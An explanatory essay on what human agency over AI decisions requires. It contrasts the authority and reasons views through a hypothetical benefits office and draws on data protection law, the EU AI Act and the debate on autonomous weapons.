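# Human agency over AI decisions: whether it requires unbroken understanding or only a person in charge

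## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

People disagree about what human agency over AI decisions requires, meaning what a person must contribute for a decision that an AI system makes or recommends to count as a human one. Such decisions include whom to interview for a job and which patient needs treatment. Organisations often keep somebody in the process to approve, monitor or overrule the system. Some people think this is enough, provided the person really has the power to decide. Others think somebody must also understand why the system decides as it does, and the most demanding version of this view requires that understanding to pass from person to person without a break.

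### The claims office

A hypothetical public office that pays a benefit illustrates the disagreement. A scoring system ranks the claims, and an official has to confirm each result before it takes effect.

Ana wrote the criteria behind the score and knows why each one exists. One lowers the score of anyone who has changed address twice in a year. She added it after a fraud that ran through short-let flats, and she knows it should not count against a woman who has moved from her home to a refuge and then to a hostel. Ben learned the work from Ana. He can explain the criteria to a claimant and revise one when the reason for it no longer applies. Carla has Ben's job title and the same legal power to overrule the system, but her screen shows only a score. She approves 200 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Dov comes later, and nobody taught him the criteria. He works them out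 from the records, along with the reasons for them as far as the records allow.

Which of the four has agency over the decisions? Ana seems an obvious answer, but she may never open a file. Carla opens 200 files a day and could reverse any of the decisions, but she could not tell a claimant why their score was low. Dov could explain it, though a sceptic might say he is guessing at other people's reasons.

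### Presence, authority and understanding

Carla has both presence and formal authority. Presence here means taking part in a decision process, regardless of what the person knows or can change. Formal authority is the recognised right to approve, reject or alter a decision, whether or not the holder can use it well.

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why being present is not enough for control. They point out that a person can influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, as when her whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Both descriptions fit Carla. She can reverse a result but has no influence over the rule about addresses, and nothing on her screen shows that the rule was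 applied.

Her position is usually called "human in the loop", which means that a person must act before a system's decision takes effect. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and may intervene. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, writing after years in operational technology and defence, complains that people use the phrase for at least four different arrangements, including the machine-learning practice of having people label data and correct outputs. He wants anyone who uses it to specify who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene and whether an override exists. These are good questions, but Carla's office could answer all of them on paper by naming her, citing her 2.4 minutes and pointing to the override button. The answers would not reveal that she does not know why the score is what it is.

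His military examples concern the opposite case, control without a person present for each decision. The Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, can detect and engage incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, because nobody can react in the two or three seconds available. A person switches it on within narrow limits and switches it off again. Saxton thinks this arrangement is bounded tightly enough to be acceptable. If he is right, people can keep a fair amount of control over a system without approving each action it takes.

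Understanding here means a grasp of why a decision rule is as it is. A person shows it by explaining the rule, applying it to new cases and saying when it should change. Someone can know the address rule well enough to recite it, but they need understanding to see at once that the woman from the refuge is an exception. Inherited understanding comes from people who already had it, through teaching and shared practice and not only through records. Ben inherited his understanding, Ana has hers as an author, and Dov's, if he has it, is a reconstruction.

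A person can have formal authority without understanding, as Carla does, or understanding without formal authority, as Dov would if the office had hired him as an archivist with no right to touch live files.

### Agency, control and responsibility

The literature tends to treat these three as one. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), for instance, describes meaningful human control as a unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. That may be right as an ideal, but it makes it easy to overlook the cases in dispute, where some of the three are present without the others.

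A person has agency over a decision when the decision is hers, meaning that she settles what it will be rather than merely passing it along. This definition is minimal because the four views below disagree about what makes a decision hers. Control is the power to make an outcome turn out one way rather than another. Responsibility is being fairly answerable for the outcome. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives two accounts of responsibility: the responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or she is a proper object of attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise.

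Suppose Carla, behind on her quota, presses "approve" by reflex. Her keystroke determines whether a family receives money, so she controls the outcome in the causal sense, but it is much less clear that she decided anything. A defender of formal authority will reply that she had agency all along and failed to use it, which is worth discussing later.

Agency can also exist without control. Ben reads a file, concludes that the low score is wrong, and enters an override for reasons he could defend before a tribunal. A software fault discards the override, so the claimant still goes unpaid. Liu and Xu say that systems built to let algorithms overrule human corrections undermine the core of meaningful human control.

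Responsibility is distinct from both. Ana retires without ever having written down the exception for refuges. Two years later the system gives a low score to a woman who has just left one, and the office refuses her claim. Ana can no longer change anything there, but the refusal is partly her fault. Carla had control, because she confirmed the refusal and could have stopped it. But on Matthias's account a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in the light of them. Carla had an alternative but lacked the facts, so on this account she is not responsible. Ben may approve a claim that rests on a forgery no careful official would have caught, in which case the decision is still his, but he is not to blame for it.

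People may still blame Carla. The term *moral crumple zone* describes cases where the person nearest to a system takes the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technologies for crisis management, gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category that she had no means to check. It links the problem to "human in the loop" requirements that amount to rubber-stamping. An office that keeps Carla at her desk mainly to have someone to name has ensured that someone can be blamed, but not that anyone is responsible.

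### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm that a system caused. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and his argument starts from ordinary practice. Someone who operates a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. Similarly, a person who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle explodes, in which case the fault is the candle-maker's. Responsibility follows control, and the manual transfers control from maker to user by describing what the machine will do.

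Machines that go on learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the software acted on data gathered after it reached Mars. The same difficulty arises when a lift system that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses a meeting. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and Matthias does not think that society will give such machines up.

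An obvious remedy is to have an expert check every output and answer for it. Matthias considers and rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. The designers meant the system for places with no senior pathologist, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The claims office has in a sense adopted this remedy, since Carla checks every output, but she is not the expert it calls for.

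The office could end up with a gap even without a learning machine. Ana's criteria are explicit rules, the kind that Matthias says people can always inspect and correct. If Ana and Ben leave and only Carla remains, the rules are as legible as before, but nobody in the office can say what they are for. This gap comes from losing the people who understood the system, which is not the cause Matthias had in mind. Continuity of understanding matters in practice because a gap can arise this way.

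*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias partly concedes the second point. When a technician loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the term "control gap", and takes the task to be building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, where the older debate looked for someone to blame. This seems a useful correction, since the woman from the refuge has a stronger interest in receiving her money than in learning whose fault it was that she did not. But it leaves open who must understand what for the risk to stay acceptable.

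### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase comes from the argument over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. In March 2013 the British government assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had been less firm. It said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war.

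*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaigning organisation Article 36, addressed this mismatch. It objected that setting parameters could not be sufficient control, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all. It called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information, including why the system has suggested a specific object as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In the claims office, Carla meets the requirement for action but not the one for information, because she gets a score without the reasons for it.

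UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a human who presses a "fire" button on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. The second premise expresses the worry about Carla in the context of weapons.

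Many states quickly took to the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain that it left room for some autonomy in weapons, made sense to people without technical knowledge, and let diplomats avoid the old dispute over how to define "autonomy". Its vagueness was part of its appeal, but UNIDIR noticed early that it also let people read "control" in different ways. Some people took it to mean an operator who makes every critical decision, while others thought that good design and reliable behaviour could provide it with nobody in the loop for each attack. UNIDIR also asked whether the control should be over the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack.

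States have not settled the matter. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), again urged them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Days later the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not give themselves a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

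Meanwhile the phrase had come into civilian use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their theory to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons, and Abbink and colleagues extend the discussion to recruitment software and other decision support, and to robots in medicine and care. Liu and Xu would grade the human role by risk. A system may handle routine data entry alone, a person supervises its work on matters such as content moderation, and a human makes the final decision in surgery or the use of weapons. They also acknowledge that the phrase has no universally accepted definition. The ambiguity that UNIDIR found in 2014 therefore persists in civilian use, and legal duties of human oversight now raise the same problem for offices like Carla's.

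### Four views and four questions

On the authority view, a person with real power to decide is enough for human agency over the decision, so the decisions on Carla's 200 files would count as hers. On the reasons view, control exists when the system responds to the relevant human reasons ("tracking") and its acts trace back to a person who understands it ("tracing"). That person might be Ben, even if Carla presses the key. On the continuity view, people have agency over a lasting decision system only while understanding of it is passed on without a break, so Ben qualifies and Dov does not. On the authorship view, agency belongs to whoever sets the terms, options and criteria of the decision, who in this office is Ana.

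Two of the disagreements between these views are philosophical. The first is whether the understanding must be unbroken, or whether Dov's would do as well as Ben's if Dov can explain and revise the same rules. The second is whose understanding counts. The official who confirms the file might need to have it, or it might be enough that someone elsewhere in the organisation does. The claimant may also have a stake in the answer.

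Evidence bears more directly on whether people without understanding control outcomes at all. If officials in Carla's position catch the system's errors often enough, the case for requiring understanding is much weaker. If they nearly always follow the score, her authority gives her little control in practice. Evidence can also help show whether people keep their understanding when they do not use it. Ben may have known the address rule thoroughly in his first year, but if he has spent the ten years since confirming scores without ever having to contest one, it is unclear how much of the rule he could still explain.

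## The view that a person with authority to decide is enough

Carla cannot explain the scores she confirms, but the minister who answers to parliament for her office probably cannot either. The authority view starts from people like the minister, who spend money, give orders and pass judgment on matters they do not understand technically, and whose decisions are still their own. If a health minister can choose a vaccine without understanding the immunology, it is not obvious why an official must know the reasoning behind a score before her decision to pay or refuse counts as her own.

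### Ministers, judges and commanders

British ministers answer for work they never see. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. During the affair the home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, told the House of Commons that a minister need not defend an official's act that he knew nothing about and disapproves of, but must still account to parliament for what went wrong. Under this rule, a minister can be answerable for a decision solely because he holds office, even if he is not to blame for it.

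Judges are in a similar position when they hear technical evidence. If two chemists in a patent trial disagree about a reaction, a judge who knows less chemistry than either has to choose between them, and the ruling is still hers. Military law goes further and attaches criminal liability to command. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander who doesn't know how his forces' weapons work can still be guilty of crimes they committed if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

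These examples support a demanding form of the authority view. The judge can question both chemists until she sees where they differ. The minister can summon the officials who wrote the policy. Article 28 applies only to forces under the commander's effective control, so a title without power over the troops would not make him liable. Each of them can reach someone who understands, whereas Carla has only a number on a screen.

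A second argument is that authority is easier to check than understanding. Anyone can look up who had the power to refuse a claim on a given day. Somebody would have to examine Ben to find out whether he understands the address rule, and the result might be out of date a year later. A claimant who wants to appeal needs a name and an office, and a law that covers thousands of offices needs a test that an inspector can apply to all of them.

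Putting a particular person in charge also makes responsibility harder to evade. Otherwise, the office using a system and the company that supplied it can blame each other when it is used badly or doesn't work. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that designated officials must have the power to override or suspend a system, stop its deployment or require further review, and must accept responsibility when things go wrong. Also, if only people who understood a system could properly use it to make decisions, power would shift towards its engineers, whom voters cannot remove.

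### How much authority is enough?

Versions of the authority view differ greatly in strength. The weakest requires only that a person take part. A stronger version requires that the person have a legal right to overrule the system, as Carla does. The strongest requires that the person also be able to use that right, which means having time to examine the case, information about it, and no penalty to fear for disagreeing. Suppose that for each override Carla must fill in a form and make a phone call, which together take 40 minutes. She could have confirmed 16 other files in that time, and her manager counts files. She still has the legal right to overrule the system, but she would be unwise to use it often.

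Almost nobody argues in print that having a person present is enough. The FedScoop piece comes close to saying that authority to decide is enough, but it rejects presence alone at the outset. Its reason is that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge anything.

Practice is often less strict. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, from a body that works on technology with London's councils, describes a growing habit of designating an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for a system, who reviews its output and then corrects it, approves it or uses it to inform a decision. One cannot tell from the title whether the officer's role is real or nominal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and, according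 to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean*, concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that organisations can sincerely believe a person is making decisions that are in fact automated.

Some organisations may know that their human review is superficial. A witness told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that people often look at an automated decision for three to five seconds and stamp it so that the organisation can avoid regulation. That is much less time than Carla's 2.4 minutes. The witness called the practice "quasi-automation".

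Authority is harder to check when a person's power on paper differs from her power in practice. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* distinguishes a stated control, such as a policy that a human will review every output, from the mechanism that makes the review happen and the evidence that it did. An inspector can check the policy in a minute. To check that Carla has a right she can use, the inspector would have to look at her workload, her screen and what happened to the last colleague who overrode the score. That is still easier than testing what she understands, but by less than the argument from publicity assumes.

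### Token review under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows why the law had to require more than for a human to be present. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that other law authorises and explicit consent. If "solely" meant that no human was involved, any organisation could avoid the rule by hiring someone to press a button.

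The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the European guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Where the law does allow a solely automated decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene. The European guidance that the ICO quotes requires this reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The reviewer must therefore have the legal right to overrule the decision, and the word "capability" goes some way towards requiring that they can use that right in practice.

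In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and they thought the human contribution was little more than symbolic. In a related case in 2021, the Amsterdam district court had found that Ola, a rival company, made certain deductions from drivers' earnings by software alone. The Uber ruling matters more for the authority view because employees were present and the company said that they decided, but the judges still wanted proof that they were in a position to do so.

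The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the bank could not explain the score.

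The bank's staff were presumably free to lend to the woman anyway, but the ruling depends on how lenders use the score in practice, not on what they are entitled to do. By the same reasoning, if Carla follows the score in nearly every file, a court might find that the decision was made before the file reached her. Unlike the bank, her office produces the score as well as acting on it, but this difference hardly strengthens the office's case.

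We learn less about token review from the largest penalty in this area. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers over suspected fraud and for suspending and permanently removing drivers over low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". It therefore did not have to decide how much involvement would have been enough. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

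European guidance has since begun to cover results as well as powers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Under the definition adopted in EDPS (2025), oversight is effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. This requires more than any version of the authority view, because a reviewer with unlimited time, full information and her manager's support would still fail the test if her interventions did not improve the decisions.

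### The British test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and later changed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators had already been reading "solely" this way, and the ICO considers the new wording a clarification of the position in its existing guidance.

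The same Act reduces the legal consequences of failing the test. It removes the general rule that solely automated decisions are lawful only in the three excepted situations, although LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* notes that protections for especially sensitive data remain. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while the bill was before parliament, called this a material relaxation. Organisations may automate decisions as long as the people affected can make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says employers can either involve people meaningfully or automate with these safeguards.

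If the claims office had that choice, it could remove Carla from the process and offer a proper review to anyone who asked. An authority theorist might well prefer this, because one official with an afternoon to spend on a disputed file has more real power over it than Carla has over any of her 200. But the woman from the refuge would have to know that something had gone wrong and have the energy to complain.

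Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants firmer law. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, states that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes this passage in *Human rights in the loop* and explains the committee's reasoning that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

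Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says that the committee asked ministers to put the point about mere presence into regulations, using their existing powers under the UK GDPR, and to ensure that people receive enough information to challenge automated decisions. The ICO had told the committee that it did not think the privacy problems were "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ministers had until 14 November 2026 to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed with no commitments, so the committee's standard is a recommendation for now.

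### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

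These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including judging eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. The Act might not cover Ana's system at all, since it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

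This is the strongest statement of the authority view in any of these laws, but McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, doubts that it will work as written. She complains that nobody has said who the person is or how to enforce the requirement, and that the systems penalise anyone who overrides them. Her opinion piece does not measure how often this happens, but Carla's 40-minute overrides illustrate the worry.

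The Act requires people to know how far to trust a system, which is different from knowing what its criteria are for. Training could teach Carla that the score is wrong in one case in 20, that it is least reliable for people with short records, and that she will be tempted to trust it too much. She would then understand the system's capacities and limits without knowing why a change of address lowers a score. A defender of authority can accept that a usable right includes knowing how far to trust the system, without conceding that Carla needs to know what its criteria are for.

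Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, finds a different weakness. She argues that the Act treats oversight mainly as a relation between a system and its designated human, although its quality depends on relations between people. Professionals learn partly by consulting one another, and a score that looks certain gives them less reason to ask. Carla could have everything that Article 26 lists and still have no colleague nearby who remembers the fraud in the short-let flats.

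### Commanders and autonomous weapons

American weapons policy relies heavily on the person in command. Under the Defense Department's 2023 directive, a weapon with full or partial autonomy must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. A weapon can meet this requirement even if a hurried operator never exercises that judgment.

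The timing of the judgment also matters. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A commander could study the area, set limits, switch the weapon on, and claim to have exercised judgment over everything that followed. Article 36's demand for control over each individual attack would rule this out for many weapons, while the American wording does not settle whether it is enough.

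Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 worried even about weapons for which a person approves each shot. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She cited Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She objected that soldiers have a legal right to refuse but cannot use it.

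The UN talks have not fixed a standard either. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, but they had not settled whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The conference allowed two years for drafting an instrument, during which the experts will also recommend its legal form. A binding protocol therefore remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in remarks reported by Anews.

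### Blame without control

The best-known objection to putting a person in charge of an automated system is researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which Carla's case illustrated. Elish named it after the part of a car that folds in a crash to absorb the impact. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she wrote that a person may come to play this part "accidentally or intentionally".

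One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went out when the controls signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, the operators took the dark light to mean it was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. They were trained and had real authority over the reactor, but the display misled them about its condition.

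One of the authority view's main advantages is that naming a person in charge makes it harder for responsibility to disappear. Elish objects that this also gives the organisation a convenient person to blame. The supplier and the managers may then have less reason to fix the system, since each failure looks like one employee's mistake.

Supporters of authority can fairly reply that the crumple zone is a case of responsibility without authority. If Carla cannot use her right to overrule, then on the strongest version of their view she was never in charge, and blaming her misapplies it. Blame should go to whoever had the power to change her quota and her screen but did not. Command responsibility likewise holds a commander answerable for what he could have prevented. The FedScoop piece also traces responsibility to choices about procurement and deployment, made long before anyone reviews a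 file.

The reply works only if somebody investigates decisions further up the chain after a failure. The Pentagon has a plan for investigating and reducing civilian harm, but its inspector general reported in May 2026 that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. One witness at the September hearing said the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians. Without that knowledge, people will tend to blame whoever approved the strike.

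The reply creates another problem for the authority view. Once responsibility moves up to the manager, the person with effective authority is no longer the person in the loop. The manager decides how Carla works and which system she uses, but he does not decide whether the woman from the refuge gets her money, and perhaps nobody does.

### What the person in charge has to know

A person needs information to use a right, and it is unclear how much information she can need before she needs understanding. Suppose the office reforms, so that Carla now has half an hour for each file, nobody counts her overrides, and her screen shows that two changes of address lowered the score. She can overrule the system whenever she likes. But a fraudster in short-let flats and a woman leaving a refuge may look much the same on the screen, and Carla still does not know what the rule was meant to catch, so she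 might approve both claims or reject both.

On the authority view, a person with authority to decide has made the decision whether or not she understood the case. A judge who misreads the evidence has still given judgment, and voters choose a government even if few of them have read a manifesto. A person can therefore have agency over a decision without deciding well. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is the view's best answer to people who demand understanding. But it also means that human agency over a decision may be worth rather little to the claimant. If the claimant wants a person in the process because a person might notice what the rule missed, she needs someone with more than authority.

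### Ana, Ben, Carla and Dov

If being present is enough, Carla has agency over her 200 files because she takes part in each decision. If the test is a legal right to overrule, she still has agency, and for a better reason, since she could have refused any of them. Under the strongest version of the view, she lacks agency because a score and 2.4 minutes per file do not let her use that right. She would have agency in the reformed office, even if she never learned why the address rule exists.

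On this view, Ben has agency over his files if he has the time and freedom to use what he knows. It makes no difference that Ana taught him. Dov, who worked out the criteria from records, has agency on the same terms if he holds Ben's post, but not if he is only the archivist. Ana had agency over the choice of criteria for as long as she had the power to set them. She had none over the individual refusals because she had no authority to change them, even though she would have understood that the woman from the refuge should have been paid.

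## The view that control means responding to human reasons

On the authority view, Ana has no agency over the refusals, even though they all follow from criteria she chose. The reasons view does connect her to them, and neither of its two conditions, tracking and tracing, requires a person at the desk. Both conditions come from a theory of ordinary human action that helps explain the view.

### Guidance control

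In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has causes they did not choose. They argued that responsibility requires "guidance control" rather than the ability to have done otherwise. A person has guidance control when her act comes from a mechanism (a process such as deliberation or habit) that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

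A moderately responsive mechanism regularly recognises reasons, including moral ones, but acts on them less reliably. It is enough that some sufficient reason would have led the person to act differently. If responsibility required people always to act on the reasons they saw, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. A woman who keeps a lost wallet although she knows she should return it is responsible if some stronger reason would have made her give it back. An agoraphobic who sees an injured man in the street and knows he ought to help, but cannot leave the house, may not meet even this standard.

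The mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for the coin toss and can be blamed for the result. A victim of brainwashing has not taken responsibility for the desires that others gave her. Ownership in this sense depends partly on a person's history, which matters later for the dispute over continuity.

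### From persons to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory to automated systems. They first broaden what counts as the mechanism behind an action. Some philosophers of mind hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings, and if so, the process by which people act can include software. The mechanism behind a refusal at the claims office would then include the score, the screen and the official.

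They next restate responsiveness to reasons as "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and would still have believed it had circumstances differed slightly and it remained true. Similarly, a military sensor tracks the presence of children at a target if it would report children whenever there were some, and would not report any if there were none. A system can give the correct answer in a particular case without tracking. Engineers once trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it did well on new photographs. But it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

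A system under meaningful human control must track both the facts and the relevant human moral reasons, and act on those reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls the two kinds of tracking "world-tracking" and "reason-tracking", and counts the changing instructions of responsible people among the reasons to be tracked. Ana's address rule counts moves accurately, so it does some world-tracking. But it lowers the score whether the claimant is fleeing violence or running a fraud, and that difference matters more to Ana than the number of moves.

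The ownership condition becomes "tracing". Philosophers already used this word to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to other people. In an emergency, pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system because they have only a split second. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do, but she has to rely on engineers and inspectors for most of that check. If an engineer or inspector failed to do their part of the check properly, responsibility for a collision may trace back to that person instead.

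The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the system's design history or its use, who understands or is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this but overestimate what the weapon can do. The two groups together meet both requirements, but no single person does, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

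### Control with nobody at the controls

These conditions can be met without an operator. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its acts may trace to a person who finished her work before it started running. Guidance control depends on the quality of the process that led to the act, not on a last-moment chance to intervene.

Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon have already exercised enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that today's procedures secure it, because requiring a general to assess a weapon does not make her able to do so. She would have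 to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law where it is used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it does something terrible. A commander may knowingly use an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon responds to her reasons even though they are bad. This seems right, because her guilt depends on her control over the weapon.

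### Near and distant reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not specify whose reasons a system should track. In 2020 Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci partly addressed this by ordering reasons from near to distant. For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She also wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these reasons is more distant from the steering than the one before. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that drivers mostly supply the near reasons, which concern how to carry out a plan, while society supplies distant ones such as values and norms.

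The scale helps identify a failure that is hard to see in any single action. A car might brake, merge and give way as its driver wishes at each moment, yet fail to follow her plan to arrive safely and not just quickly. Similarly, software that clears Carla's queue serves one of her near reasons but may defeat the purpose of the benefit.

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that this literature confuses two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Somebody who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, since theories of responsibility depend on them. An addict acts on a powerful motivating reason every time he takes the drug, but he lacks control because he cannot act on the normative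 reasons to stop. On this reading, software that did exactly what Carla's manager wanted could still fail the tracking condition.

His correction raises in a new way the question of whose reasons count. According to classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person to promote happiness is equally a reason for everyone else. If all moral reasons are like this, none of them belongs to the operator more than to the designer, so we cannot determine who controls a system by finding that it tracks them. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, but they would then disagree with many moral philosophers. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which he thinks is the most plausible option.

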